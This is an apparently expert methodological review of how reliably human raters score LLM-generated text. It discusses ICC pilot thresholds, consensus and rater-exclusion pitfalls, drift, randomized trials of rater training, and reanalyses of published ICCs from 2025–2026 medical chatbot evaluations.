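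Some cases will still be hard to score. The expert in the science study flagged five of the 80 conversations because the rubric did not make clear how to score them, scored them as well as the existing wording allowed, and kept them in the results. This is better than changing the rubric late or quietly removing the cases, because readers can see how often the definitions failed.

For the main scoring, Ariel and Laban had raters work in batches of no more than 20 responses, score the three dimensions in a fixed order without changing earlier scores, and give a written reason for any extreme score.

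### Pilot pass marks

Pilot sets are usually too small to justify starting the main scoring once the ICC reaches a target such as 0.75. With ten outputs and three raters, a consistency ICC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.92. With five outputs, as in the voice-agent pilot, the interval would be about 0.25 to 0.97.

The same theory gives the chance of a wrong decision if scores are normally distributed. With ten outputs, three raters and a pass mark of 0.75, a panel with a true ICC of 0.60 would pass about 13% of the time, and one with a true ICC of 0.85 would fail about 18% of the time.

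Repeating the pilot until it succeeds makes a false pass more likely. If the raters learn nothing between rounds and the team stops at the first pass, the weaker panel has about a 35% chance of passing within three rounds. An improvement from, say, 0.55 to 0.78 would look like proof that the discussions had worked.

A team that wants a pass mark can apply it to the lower limit of the confidence interval. A pilot with ten outputs and three raters needs a consistency ICC of about 0.83 for that limit to exceed 0.60. Many good panels would fail this test, so the team would probably need a larger pilot.

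Small pilots are much better at finding a strict rater. The standard error of the difference between two raters' averages is

√(2 × remainder variance / number of outputs)

With the remainder variance of 0.189 from the six-output example, this is 0.27 points for five outputs and 0.19 for ten. Even five outputs are enough to detect a full-point gap like the one between A and C, but a gap of a third of a point could easily be chance. Ten outputs are also enough to show that two people read a definition differently. It therefore makes more sense to use the pilot to find specific problems, as the survey team did, and to estimate the ICC from the main set.

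### Settled scores and missing raters

Ten Hove and colleagues warn against computing an ICC from ratings that have been settled by discussion, and this applies to the main set as well as the pilot. After the main scoring, Ariel and Laban applied a rule that a gap of two points or more led to a discussion and a consensus score. This is a reasonable way to get a better final score for a disputed response, but agreement has to be measured using the scores from before the discussion.

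In the six-output example, only output 5 has a gap of two points. If the raters agree on a score of 2 for it and the team recalculates, ICC(A,1) rises from 0.76 to 0.83 and ICC(C,1) from 0.88 to 0.92. This increase is not evidence that the raters would agree any better about a seventh output. If they agreed on a score for every output, both ICCs would be exactly 1.

Removing a rater who disagrees has a similar effect, and a team can get a high score on either measure by choosing whom to remove. In the example, removing C gives an ICC(A,1) of 0.84, but consistency falls to 0.82 because A and B order the outputs differently. C ranks the outputs exactly as A does, and removing B instead gives a perfect consistency of 1.00.

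Sometimes a team has good reason to exclude a rater, such as one who gave every output the same score without reading it. The team should set the criteria for exclusion in advance, and they shouldn't depend on the other raters' scores. The team should also report the ICC with everyone included. Otherwise the published value describes a panel that the team selected for agreement, and another group of experts would probably agree less.

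Gan and colleagues used a milder form of correction. After the main comparisons, they asked raters to redo any set with missing answers or circular preferences, where a rater prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Asking raters to redo choices that contradict each other is easier to defend than asking them to redo choices that differ from other people's. But circular preferences are also a sign that the reports are hard to tell apart, so redoing those sets removes some real noise. The reported agreement, a Kendall's W of 0.51 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, may be somewhat higher than the first attempts would have given.

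### Drift during the main scoring

Raters who agree after calibration can start to disagree again as they tire or develop their own habits. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked for this during scoring in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. After training and calibration, six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. The team calculated agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the raters general feedback.

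The clinicians' overall agreement was 0.77, measured with Krippendorff's alpha rather than an ICC. The study also reports a value of 0.81, which compares an LLM judge with the clinicians' consensus. Bentley and colleagues used the nominal version of alpha, which treats all disagreements as equally serious, so choosing "best practice" when a colleague chose "high potential for harm" counted the same as choosing the category in between. The verbal labels for ICCs therefore don't apply to the 0.77. All three clinicians chose the same category in 75% of the 450 judgments, which covered five dimensions for each conversation.

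The design makes drift hard to identify, because each set of 30 conversations came from a different chatbot. If agreement fell in the last set, the clinicians might have drifted, or that chatbot might have been harder to rate. The second explanation is plausible because agreement in the practice ratings was lower for chatbots that gave longer and more complicated answers. With only 30 conversations per set, agreement could also vary noticeably by chance.

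Mixing the models within every batch avoids most of this confusion. When raters finish one model before starting the next, drift adds directly to the difference between the models' average scores. Raters may still drift when the order is random, but the effect is spread across all the models as noise. The voice-agent study gave each rater the recordings in a different random order so that tiredness would not affect everyone on the same recordings.

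Checking agreement batch by batch also misses drift that the raters share. If all three physicians gradually become 0.3 points stricter, the ICC within each batch stays the same, but a model they score last loses 0.3 points. To detect this, the team can repeat some early outputs in the last batch without telling the raters and compare the two sets of scores.

Ten repeated outputs are enough for a useful check. If all of the remainder variance of 0.189 were noise, the standard error of the change in average score would be 0.19 points for one rater and 0.11 for three raters combined. A drift of 0.3 points shared by all three raters would then be detectable, but the same drift in a single rater might not be.

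## Training experiments: whether calibration improves agreement

In randomized trials, trained raters have generally agreed with one another no better than untrained raters. Before-and-after studies often show gains, some of them large, but raters can improve between two rounds of scoring even without training. Nearly all of this research comes from medical education, language testing and workplace appraisal, where people apply rubrics to students' performances, essays or employees' work. There are also few studies. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, searched seven databases and found only 14 prospective studies of whether training improves physicians' evaluations of trainees.

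### Agreement, self-consistency and accuracy

The ICC measures agreement between raters, but training can also affect self-consistency and accuracy. Self-consistency is how closely a rater's scores match when scoring the same output twice. Accuracy is how close a rater's scores are to reference scores, which usually come from a panel of experts.

Training can improve agreement while reducing accuracy. In the six-output example, raising rater C's scores by one point increases ICC(A,1) from 0.76 to 0.89. The panel's average distance from the reference scores falls from 0.50 to 0.17 points if the reference matches rater A's scores, but grows from 0.61 to 0.94 points if it matches C's original scores. The ICC rises equally in both cases, so a study that reports only the ICC can't show whether the raters became more accurate.

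### Trials with an untrained group

In *Effect of Faculty Development on Mini-CEX Score Reliability and Accuracy*, a Mayo Clinic randomized trial published in 2009, physicians scored videos of residents (doctors in training) seeing patients. Of the 31 physicians in the randomized part, some attended a workshop right away and the rest after the results had been measured. The workshop used lectures, videos and discussion to teach physicians about common rating errors, what each dimension meant and the standard for each score.

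| Group | ICC before | ICC four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| No workshop yet | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.19), and the workshop did not improve accuracy, measured against the performance levels scripted for the videos. The untrained group's ICC rose by 0.10. In a trial with no untrained group, a rise of that size would have looked like a benefit of the workshop. The physicians who took the workshop became more confident, from 3.8 to 4.4 on a 6-point scale, so raters' belief that a session helped is poor evidence that it did.

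A much larger trial reached a similar result. *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (Yeates, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) randomized 171 examiners from 12 UK medical schools. The 87 examiners in the trained group scored two example videos of students, saw an expert panel's scores and reasons, and discussed the differences for ten minutes. Both groups then scored two new videos on a scale from 6 to 27. Training had no significant effect on how far examiners' scores were from the group average (p = 0.27) or from the panel's scores (p = 0.71). The trial was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in variability, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

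Training seemed to help examiners judge a borderline performance that the panel had failed. Of the trained examiners, 37% also failed it, compared with 21% of untrained examiners. But trained examiners were slightly less likely to pass the good performance (89% against 94%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Training may therefore have made examiners stricter in general, rather than better at telling a pass from a fail. The reference score for the borderline video was also uncertain, because the panel members' scores ranged from 10 to 21.

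Yeates and colleagues also report a benefit for outliers, the examiners whose score for the first video they watched was far from the average. On the borderline video, the outliers' median distance from the group average was 3.0 points with training and 4.7 without. The way the study picked outliers probably biases this comparison in favor of training. Untrained examiners watched one of the two test videos first, so the same score that made them outliers also counted in their group's result. Trained examiners watched a practice video first, so their later scores could move closer to the average by chance alone.

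Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomized 47 surgeons to training or no training before they scored trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found that the training had no significant effect.

It is unclear whether more training works better. Yeates and colleagues cite a program by Kogan and colleagues that spread six hours of training over three months and moderately reduced the variability of examiners' scores. But *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found no consistent relationship between the length of training and its results. In one of those studies, Newble and colleagues (1980) gave some of their 18 examiners two and a half hours of training, others half an hour and others none. When the examiners scored the same videos again two months later,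 training had not significantly improved agreement.

### Better accuracy without better agreement

The strongest evidence for training comes from research on workplace appraisal and concerns accuracy. Much of this research tests frame-of-reference training, in which raters learn what each level of performance looks like, practice on examples and compare their scores with reference scores.

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) is a meta-analysis with four outcomes: leniency, the accuracy of ratings, the accuracy of raters' observations, and halo, which is the tendency to let a general impression influence every score. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated this meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. Agreement between raters was not one of the four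 outcomes, so this literature is at best indirect evidence about the ICC.

The size of the improvement also depends on how researchers define accuracy. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains for differential accuracy, the correlation between a rater's scores and the reference scores on each dimension. Like the consistency ICC, this measure is unaffected by constant differences in severity, so training that improves it may still leave some raters stricter than others.

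Frame-of-reference training needs reference scores, but many LLM evaluation teams calibrate raters by asking them to discuss their differences until they agree. Without reference scores, raters have no way to find out that their shared standard is wrong.

McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately. Practice in rating improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the gain. The instruction itself improved agreement between raters, but did not make them more accurate than a control group. This is direct experimental evidence that training can improve agreement without bringing raters closer to the reference scores. The findings also suggest that raters should spend more of a calibration session scoring outputs and checking their scores, and less listening to explanations of the rubric.

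The results conflict even for accuracy. Two of the studies in Thampy and colleagues' review compared trained and untrained raters on performances that the training had not used. Weitz and colleagues (2014) gave physicians a 90-minute workshop four days before they scored students' physical examinations, and found no measurable effect on accuracy. Watari and colleagues (2023) gave physical therapists two 90-minute online discussions, and the trained group was more accurate than the control group right afterward and a month later, though raters who were already accurate did not benefit. The second study offered twice as much training, but its raters and tasks also differed, so the extra time may not explain the result.

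### Self-consistency improves more than severity

Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied 16 raters, half of them experienced, who scored overlapping subsets of 60 English placement essays before and after training. The FACETS program estimates each rater's severity and checks how closely the rater's scores match those expected from that severity and the quality of the essays. Training made raters more self-consistent, but they still differed in severity.

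This kind of training should therefore raise the consistency ICC more than the absolute-agreement ICC. But the study compared the same raters before and after training, so practice may have produced some of the improvement.

Eckes cites several other language-testing studies in which raters still differed markedly in severity after training, and one in which these differences persisted in groups of raters for three years. A team that needs absolute agreement should therefore measure severity in the main set, even if calibration seemed to go well. If every rater scores every output, or the overlap between raters is well planned, the team can also estimate each rater's severity and adjust the scores for it.

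Training can also shift the whole panel's scores. In Weitz and colleagues' study, trained physicians were stricter than untrained ones, and two other studies in Thampy and colleagues' review found that trained examiners gave lower marks or failed more students. In one of these two, the trained examiners' scores also varied more. A shift that all the raters share does not change the ICC, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of an earlier evaluation with untrained raters.

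### A before-and-after study of LLM responses

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) measured whether chatbots that give mental-health support take over the user's coping and decisions. Seven graduate students in psychology coded a calibration set, attended a workshop about their disagreements and coded again. They coded 20 attributes, such as whether a response was directive and whether its empathy was accurate. Three experts, who had also written the coding scheme, agreed on reference codes. The table shows how often each student matched those codes.

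| Annotator | Before workshop | After workshop | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

Badawi and colleagues report an average gain of 4.6 points and conclude that the calibration was effective. That average leaves out annotator 7, whom they excluded for low agreement. With all seven annotators, the gain is 3.8 points.

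The study reports gains by annotator but not by attribute. After the workshop, the six remaining annotators matched the experts on 87% of codes for the user's message, 78% of codes for the chatbot's response and 73% of yes-or-no risk flags. Without the corresponding figures from before the workshop, readers cannot tell which definitions the discussion clarified.

These figures also don't match the table of gains. Their average after the workshop, weighted by the number of codes of each type, is 77.0%, but the table gives 78.8%. If 77.0% and the first-round figures are correct, the six annotators gained an average of 2.8 points instead of 4.6, and two of them got slightly or clearly worse. Different rules for counting a match might explain the 1.8-point difference, but that difference is large compared with the gain.

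The second round almost certainly used new material. The appendix refers to "different calibration sets", and each annotator produced about 400 codes per round. A turn (one user message with five chatbot responses) required 80 codes, so each round covered about five turns. Two rounds with different turns would make ten, which is the total the study reports. One table refers to ten turns in the second round alone, but the percentages for that round fit five.

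Because the second round used new material, the annotators could not simply remember the agreed codes, but the second five turns may also have been easier than the first. An easier set would raise everyone's results together, so the improvement among most annotators is weaker evidence than it seems. Chance could also change one annotator's result by about six points between rounds, even if all 400 codes were independent. The real margin is wider because the codes come from only five user messages.

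Three of the four annotators who started lowest made the largest gains. A useful workshop would produce this pattern, but so would chance, since people with unusually low results tend to score closer to average the next time.

These gains in accuracy are some evidence that the annotators moved closer to the experts, but the ICC measures how closely raters agree with one another. The study reports agreement between annotators only for the second round, when pairs of them matched on 75.6% of codes, so it gives no evidence on whether that agreement improved. It also has no untrained group, so the gain in accuracy may come from practice rather than training.

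### How an ICC can rise without better raters

Some before-and-after gains are too large to dismiss as chance. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, which tested a new form for scoring how residents teach, the ICC rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training, and exact agreement with an expert's ratings rose by 36%. Raters who start with almost no agreement can improve a lot by learning what the items mean. Many LLM evaluations also use newly written rubrics, so their raters may benefit more from training than the physicians in the Mayo Clinic trial, whose ICC was already about 0.4. Still, a before-and-after gain has several possible explanations besides training.

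If raters score the same outputs before and after a discussion, they can remember the scores they agreed on and repeat them. Reusing items therefore biases a study toward finding a benefit, which makes Newble and colleagues' negative result more convincing. However, two months may have been long enough for the examiners to forget the videos and some of the training.

Raters get used to a scale through practice, which may be why the untrained physicians in the Mayo Clinic trial improved. *Rater training* found that practice affected accuracy even without feedback. Thampy and colleagues describe a similar result from Byrne and colleagues (2016), in which 80 participants scored videos of two exam tasks. Participants were more accurate when they had seen the same task before, but the training did not improve their accuracy.

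The ICC rises when the outputs rated after calibration vary more in quality than those rated before. The Mayo Clinic trial also compared physicians' ratings of real patient visits in the year before the workshop and the year after. The ICC rose from 0.18 to 0.34, but the standard error of measurement was about the same in both years. If the errors were exactly the same size, the variance between visits must have more than doubled, and the ICC rose for that reason rather than because the physicians rated more consistently.

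Teams are more likely to hold or repeat a workshop when the first ICC is low. Some low values are due to chance, particularly with small pilot sets, and the next value will then usually be higher whether or not the raters attend a workshop in between.

A team with only one panel can rule out some of these explanations with little extra work. It can draw three sets of outputs at random from the same pool, have the raters score two sets before the workshop and one after, and withhold all feedback until the workshop. The change in agreement between the first two sets estimates the effect of practice. The team should compare the rater and remainder variances as well as the ICCs, because larger differences among the outputs automatically raise the ICC but not those variances. With three raters, the estimate of rater variance will still be very uncertain.

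### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly assign raters to three groups. The first would only read the rubric, the second would also score a calibration set alone, and the third would read the rubric, score the same set, and then discuss it. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of practice, and comparing the last two would show what discussion adds. Raters who discuss outputs influence one another, so the trial should assign and analyze them as panels.

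Raters in all the groups would then score the same new outputs, working alone and in random order. These outputs should come from several models and cover a realistic range of quality. Because every group scores the same outputs, a difference in ICC between groups can't come from differences in the outputs.

The trial needs separate measures for each outcome:

- For agreement, it should report the single-rater ICC for both absolute agreement and consistency, along with the rater and remainder variances.
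- For self-consistency, raters should score some outputs a second time without being told.
- For accuracy, experts who take no part in the calibration sessions should set the reference scores, working independently before they discuss them.

The main obstacle is the number of raters needed. Yeates and colleagues calculated that they needed 64 examiners per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in variability, which would roughly halve the variance. Three groups of that size would require 192 raters, and more if the members of a panel influence one another strongly. LLM evaluations with expert raters often use three to seven.

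Several teams could run the trial together without leaving any raters untrained. Each team would recruit raters as usual, and its panel would be randomly assigned to score a shared test set either before or after its calibration session. Every panel would be calibrated before it scored its own main set, so the only extra work for each team would be scoring the test set. This simpler version can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of practice unless the panels tested before calibration first score the calibration outputs without discussing them.

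## Published evaluations: what ICC values are reported for LLM-generated text

Studies of LLM-written medical text from 2025 and 2026 report ICCs from 0.19 to 0.97, usually after some form of rater training. Much of that range depends on whether the ICC is for a single rater or the mean of several, and on how much the outputs differed in quality.

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a rubric called the PDSQI-9 in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*. Three LLMs wrote 200 summaries of patients' earlier visits, each meant for a physician about to see the patient. Raters score eight of the rubric's nine attributes, such as accuracy and thoroughness, on a 5-point scale. For the ninth, stigmatizing language, they answer yes or no.

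Three senior physicians, who had already tried out drafts of the rubric, scored three exemplar cases. The raters used these scored cases as reference material in a live training session, and they could ask questions and raise disagreements on the practice days that followed. Each rater then scored three more cases alone. The main scoring started once the team had established that the raters agreed.

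Croxford and colleagues give no figure for that agreement, and three cases were too few to produce a useful one. If five raters scored three cases with a single-rater consistency ICC of 0.57, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.98.

Five junior physicians did most of the scoring, and two senior physicians scored a subset. The paper's results list 779 summaries, but there were only 200, so 779 must be the number of completed evaluations. At a median of about 11 minutes each, the evaluations took roughly 140 hours.

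### One physician or five

Croxford and colleagues report an overall ICC of 0.867, which they call strong reliability, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575, which they call moderate agreement. They note that the ICC is based on variance and alpha on observed disagreement, but a more important difference is that they chose ICC(3,k), which measures the reliability of the mean of five physicians' scores. For one physician's scores, the inverse Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867), or 0.57, so averaging explains nearly the whole gap between the ICC and alpha.

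The same conversion works for the separate attributes.

| Attribute | ICC, mean of five | Implied ICC, one rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Median score (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.78 | 0.765 | 4 (1 to 5) |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.67 | 0.663 | 4 (3 to 5) |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.43 | 0.421 | 4 (2 to 5) |
| Organized | 0.792 | 0.43 | 0.400 | 3 (2 to 4) |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 | 5 (4 to 5) |
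| Useful | 0.751 | 0.38 | 0.348 | 3 (3 to 4) |
| Synthesized | 0.611 | 0.24 | 0.308 | 3 (3 to 4) |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.146 | 5 (4 to 5) |

Except on Synthesized, alpha is 0.01 to 0.04 lower than the implied value for one rater. Unlike the consistency ICC, alpha counts differences in rater severity as error, so the small gap suggests that the five physicians were about equally strict.

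One physician's accuracy score is much less dependable than the ICC of 0.791 would lead a reader to expect. The ICC for a single physician is 0.43, which means that error accounts for more of the variation in scores than true differences between summaries do. The lower value would apply to a hospital that adopted this rubric and had one physician check each summary.

The overall ICC is also higher than the ICCs for six of the eight attributes. It was probably calculated from one table containing the scores for all attributes, since the interval around the overall alpha (0.539 to 0.609) is much narrower than the interval for any single attribute. Part of the variance between rows in such a table comes from the attributes themselves. Nearly every summary scored higher for comprehensibility than for usefulness, and raters who reproduce that difference raise the ICC even if they don't distinguish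 one summary from another.

The paper also reports an overall Cronbach's alpha of 0.879 as evidence that the attributes measure one underlying quality. That would require the eight attributes to be the items in the formula, which the paper's factor analysis makes unlikely. The largest eigenvalue of the correlations between the attributes, which reflects how strongly they rise and fall together, is 2.648. With that eigenvalue, alpha across eight attributes can't exceed (8/7) × (1 − 1/2.648), or 0.71. The 0.879 was therefore probably calculated with the raters as the items, which would make it a second estimate of how well they agree.

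### Two intervals for one number

When no ratings are missing, ICC(3,k) and Cronbach's alpha across raters are equal. In Croxford and colleagues' results, the two match for seven of the eight attributes but differ for Synthesized (0.611 and 0.666). Raters first had to decide whether the notes gave the LLM anything to synthesize, and they all agreed on only 8.5% of 117 summaries. Many probably left the score blank when they saw nothing to synthesize, and the two calculations may have handled the missing scores differently.

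The intervals should match too, but they are very different.

| Attribute | Estimate | Interval printed for the ICC | Interval printed for Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.792 to 0.796 | 0.728 to 0.847 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.790 to 0.793 | 0.724 to 0.845 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.497 to 0.506 | 0.340 to 0.630 |

The paper names Shrout and Fleiss's procedure for the first set of limits and a procedure by Feldt for the second. For this version of the ICC, both procedures use the same F distribution and give the same limits. With 117 summaries and five raters, the limits for Thorough are 0.73 and 0.85, which agrees with the wider interval. An interval as narrow as 0.792 to 0.796 would require about 100,000 summaries.

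The narrow intervals are therefore almost certainly wrong, and they make the results look far more precise than they are. For one physician scoring thoroughness, the wider interval corresponds to an ICC between 0.35 and 0.53. The overall ICC has the same problem, with a printed interval of 0.867 to 0.868. *Development and validation of the provider documentation summarization quality instrument* (2025), the version in the medical informatics journal *JAMIA*, repeats that interval and has the same reliability table.

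### Summaries with errors put in on purpose

Croxford and colleagues wanted summaries that ranged from good to bad, partly to test whether the rubric could tell them apart. They wrote one set of instructions for doing the task well and another that induced errors, such as invented facts and omissions. GPT-4o wrote 100 summaries from random mixtures of the two sets. Two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3-8B, wrote 50 each using only the instructions that induced errors.

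This worked for most attributes. Citations had the highest ICC and the most spread-out scores, with the middle half running from 1 to 5. The spread may not be the only reason for the high ICC, since it is also easier to judge whether a summary has citations than whether it is useful.

The ICC for comprehensibility is 0.500. No summary received a 1, and at least half the scores were 5s. Croxford and colleagues explain that it was hard to make the models write incomprehensible summaries. The low ICC may therefore reflect the narrow range of scores rather than poor judgment of clarity.

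Accuracy scores have the same median and interquartile range as comprehensibility scores, but their ICC is 0.791. Accuracy scores covered the whole scale, and a minority of seriously wrong summaries is enough to create variance.

The wider range makes the ICC higher than a hospital that uses one good model should expect. If that model's summaries had half the variance of those in the study and the physicians' errors stayed the same size, the overall ICC would fall from 0.57 to 0.39 for one physician and from 0.87 to 0.77 for the mean of five.

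### Four raters and a month of delusions

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) report both single-rater and average-rater ICCs for each outcome. They sent the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day, to 15 LLMs. The imaginary user begins with worries about online tracking and ends up convinced that the chatbot is an ally against a conspiracy. Four trained psychology students rated all 449 responses, one fewer than planned because one model ended the conversation before its last reply.

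The main outcome was the recognition stage. A response scores 1 if it treats the user's claims as ordinary questions about technology and 4 if it consistently treats them as signs of a mental health problem.

| Outcome | ICC(2,1), one rater | ICC(2,4), mean of four |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition stage | 0.820 | 0.948 |
| Education about technology | 0.621 | 0.868 |
| Recommendations | 0.593 | 0.854 |
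| Psychological interpretation | 0.512 | 0.807 |
| Emotional support | 0.365 | 0.697 |
| Confidence of the response | 0.326 | 0.660 |
| Psychoeducation | 0.280 | 0.609 |

On Koo and Li's scale, the last three have poor reliability for a single rater but moderate reliability for the mean of four raters. If a paper reported only the right-hand column, all its values would be 0.60 or higher.

Sterna and colleagues conclude that these three outcomes are not reliable enough to analyze further, but they still compare models on emotional support, with a warning about its reliability. Once the models had clearly recognized a clinical problem, GPT-5.1 Thinking averaged 2.71 out of 3 for support across 7 responses, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.06 across 26. The comparison is more defensible than the warning implies because averaging cancels much of the random error in individual ratings, although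 it would not cancel a misunderstanding that the raters shared.

One of the four raters gave higher recognition scores, with a mean of 2.47 compared with 2.09 to 2.21 for the other three. Weighted kappa was 0.68 to 0.70 between this rater and each of the others, and 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three. Sterna and colleagues call this a difference in severity and use the median of the four scores to limit its effect.

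Severity can explain only a small part of the drop in kappa. The published counts of responses at each stage imply a variance of about 1.6 in the recognition scores. With that much variance, a constant gap of a third of a point would lower kappa from about 0.93 to 0.90. The rest of the drop must come from disagreements about particular responses, which subtracting a constant from this rater's scores would not remove. The median does limit the influence of one unusual score, whatever its cause.

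Agreement within each model's conversation is very different from the pooled values. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but negative for the four models whose consensus score never left stage 1. Sterna and colleagues note that the raters agreed most about these four. Scores in those conversations varied so little that a few stray ones pushed alpha below zero.

The pooled ICC of 0.820 partly reflects large differences between models, some of which recognized the problem within days and some never. It also comes from only 15 conversations, in which one day's score is usually close to the next day's. A standard confidence interval, calculated as if the 449 responses were independent, would therefore be too narrow.

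The study's conclusions depend mainly on when each model changed its approach, and Sterna and colleagues also calculated the reliability of those dates. The single-rater ICC was 0.84 for the first day of clinical framing and 0.92 for the first day of stable clinical framing. The four raters' dates typically spanned three days.

### A flag that meant different things

The raters also flagged responses that told the user to stop the conversation and seek professional help. Alpha for this flag was 0.17. One rater flagged 38% of responses and another flagged 6%, because some raters counted any advice to get treatment while others counted only explicit advice to leave the chatbot.

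Sterna and colleagues kept the flag but split it into two levels. Level A covers any recommendation of professional mental health care, and Level B covers explicit advice to limit or stop using the chatbot. An adjudicator recoded the flagged responses, and a second coder independently checked a random sample of 43. The two coders agreed on 95.3% of the Level B codes (kappa 0.90) and 83.7% of the Level A codes (kappa 0.68).

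This is a good fix, and the paper reports the original failure openly. The second coder was stricter in all nine disagreements, and the paper concludes that its counts may be slightly too high. The excess could be considerable for Level A, which the adjudicator found in 24 of the 43 sampled responses and the second coder in 17. If the stricter reading held throughout, the total of 118 days with a Level A recommendation would fall to about 84.

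A pilot would probably have revealed the ambiguity, because in a random set of 20 responses, one of those two raters would have flagged about eight and the other about one.

### Medical evaluations from 2026

Most published ICCs for LLM text come from studies that compare chatbots' answers to medical questions. For *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease. Five clinicians took a 90-minute training session. Two days later they independently scored 30 calibration responses, then discussed their disagreements. Those responses answered five separate questions, and the team excluded them from every analysis. In the main scoring, the clinicians worked independently and did not reconcile differences in their scores.

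| Outcome | ICC(2,1), one rater (95% interval) | ICC(2,5), mean of five (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.647 (0.597 to 0.696) | 0.902 (0.881 to 0.920) |
| Empathy | 0.552 (0.496 to 0.608) | 0.860 (0.831 to 0.886) |
| Global quality | 0.678 (0.631 to 0.724) | 0.913 (0.895 to 0.929) |
| DISCERN | 0.841 (0.811 to 0.867) | 0.963 (0.955 to 0.970) |
| EQIP | 0.855 (0.824 to 0.881) | 0.967 (0.959 to 0.974) |

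Yu and colleagues consider an ICC of 0.75 or higher acceptable. The ICCs for accuracy and empathy meet this threshold for the mean rating of five clinicians, which the study used to compare the chatbots, but not for a single clinician's rating.

The first three rows report single scores from 1 to 5, while the last two report total scores from questionnaires about the quality of patient information, with 16 and 20 items. Each clinician's total averages out some of the error in the separate items, which is a likely reason for the higher ICCs. A team that finds a one-item quality score unreliable could therefore break it into several specific items before hiring more raters.

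These ICCs also pool ratings of six chatbots, whose median accuracy scores ranged from 3.60 to 4.80. At least half of Gemini's 42 answers had an average accuracy score of exactly 4.00, so an ICC for Gemini alone could be much lower than 0.647.

### The same raters with different outputs

In *Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026), the same three experts scored three kinds of text about care after childbirth from ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3. Before scoring, the experts discussed the definitions and sample responses at different score levels, and the team excluded those samples from the data.

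| Text | Outputs | ICC(2,1) | ICC(2,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to guideline questions | 180 | 0.19 to 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.73 |
| Answers to patients' own questions | 240 | 0.34 to 0.83 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| Nursing care plans | 240 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.90 |

The experts and their calibration were the same in all three rows, so different training can't explain the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low values to the guideline questions, on which most answers received fairly high scores that differed only slightly. For correctness, the experts' median score was 4 for all 90 of ChatGPT's answers, and DeepSeek's averaged 3.88.

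Assuming normally distributed errors, rough estimates from the published averages, standard deviations and ICCs suggest that most of the increase in the ICC for safety came from greater variation between answers. The variance between answers rose from about 0.09 on the guideline questions to 0.66 on the patients' questions. The experts were also somewhat more consistent on the patients' questions, with the typical error of one expert's score falling from about 0.6 to 0.5 points.

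Much of that wider range came from a gap between the two models. For the completeness of answers to patients' questions, ChatGPT averaged 4.68, while DeepSeek's final scores were all 3. This difference accounts for about 86% of the variance in the final scores. The ICC of 0.83 for one expert therefore mainly shows that the experts could tell ChatGPT's answers from DeepSeek's by completeness.

Readability had the lowest ICC for the patients' questions, at 0.34 for one expert. Both models scored above 4 on it.

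### When a paper gives only the average

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested whether giving LLMs access to a guideline on mouth cancer improves their answers. Three surgeons calibrated by jointly assessing 10 pilot responses, then scored 900 answers. The paper reports only ICC(2,k), but the single-rater values can be calculated from it using k = 3.

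| Outcome | ICC(2,3), as published | 95% interval | Implied ICC, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.959 | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.968 | 0.91 to 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Clarity | 0.737 | 0.67 to 0.79 | 0.48 |

The ICCs for accuracy and comprehensiveness remain high after the conversion, but the ICC for clarity drops to 0.48. Even the published clarity value of 0.737 is "moderate" by the thresholds the team set in advance, although the paper calls it good.

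The accuracy scores varied widely, which helps explain the high ICC. The six systems' mean scores ranged from 2.54 to 3.80, with standard deviations above 1, and a later analysis found that differences between the questions accounted for 71% of the variance.

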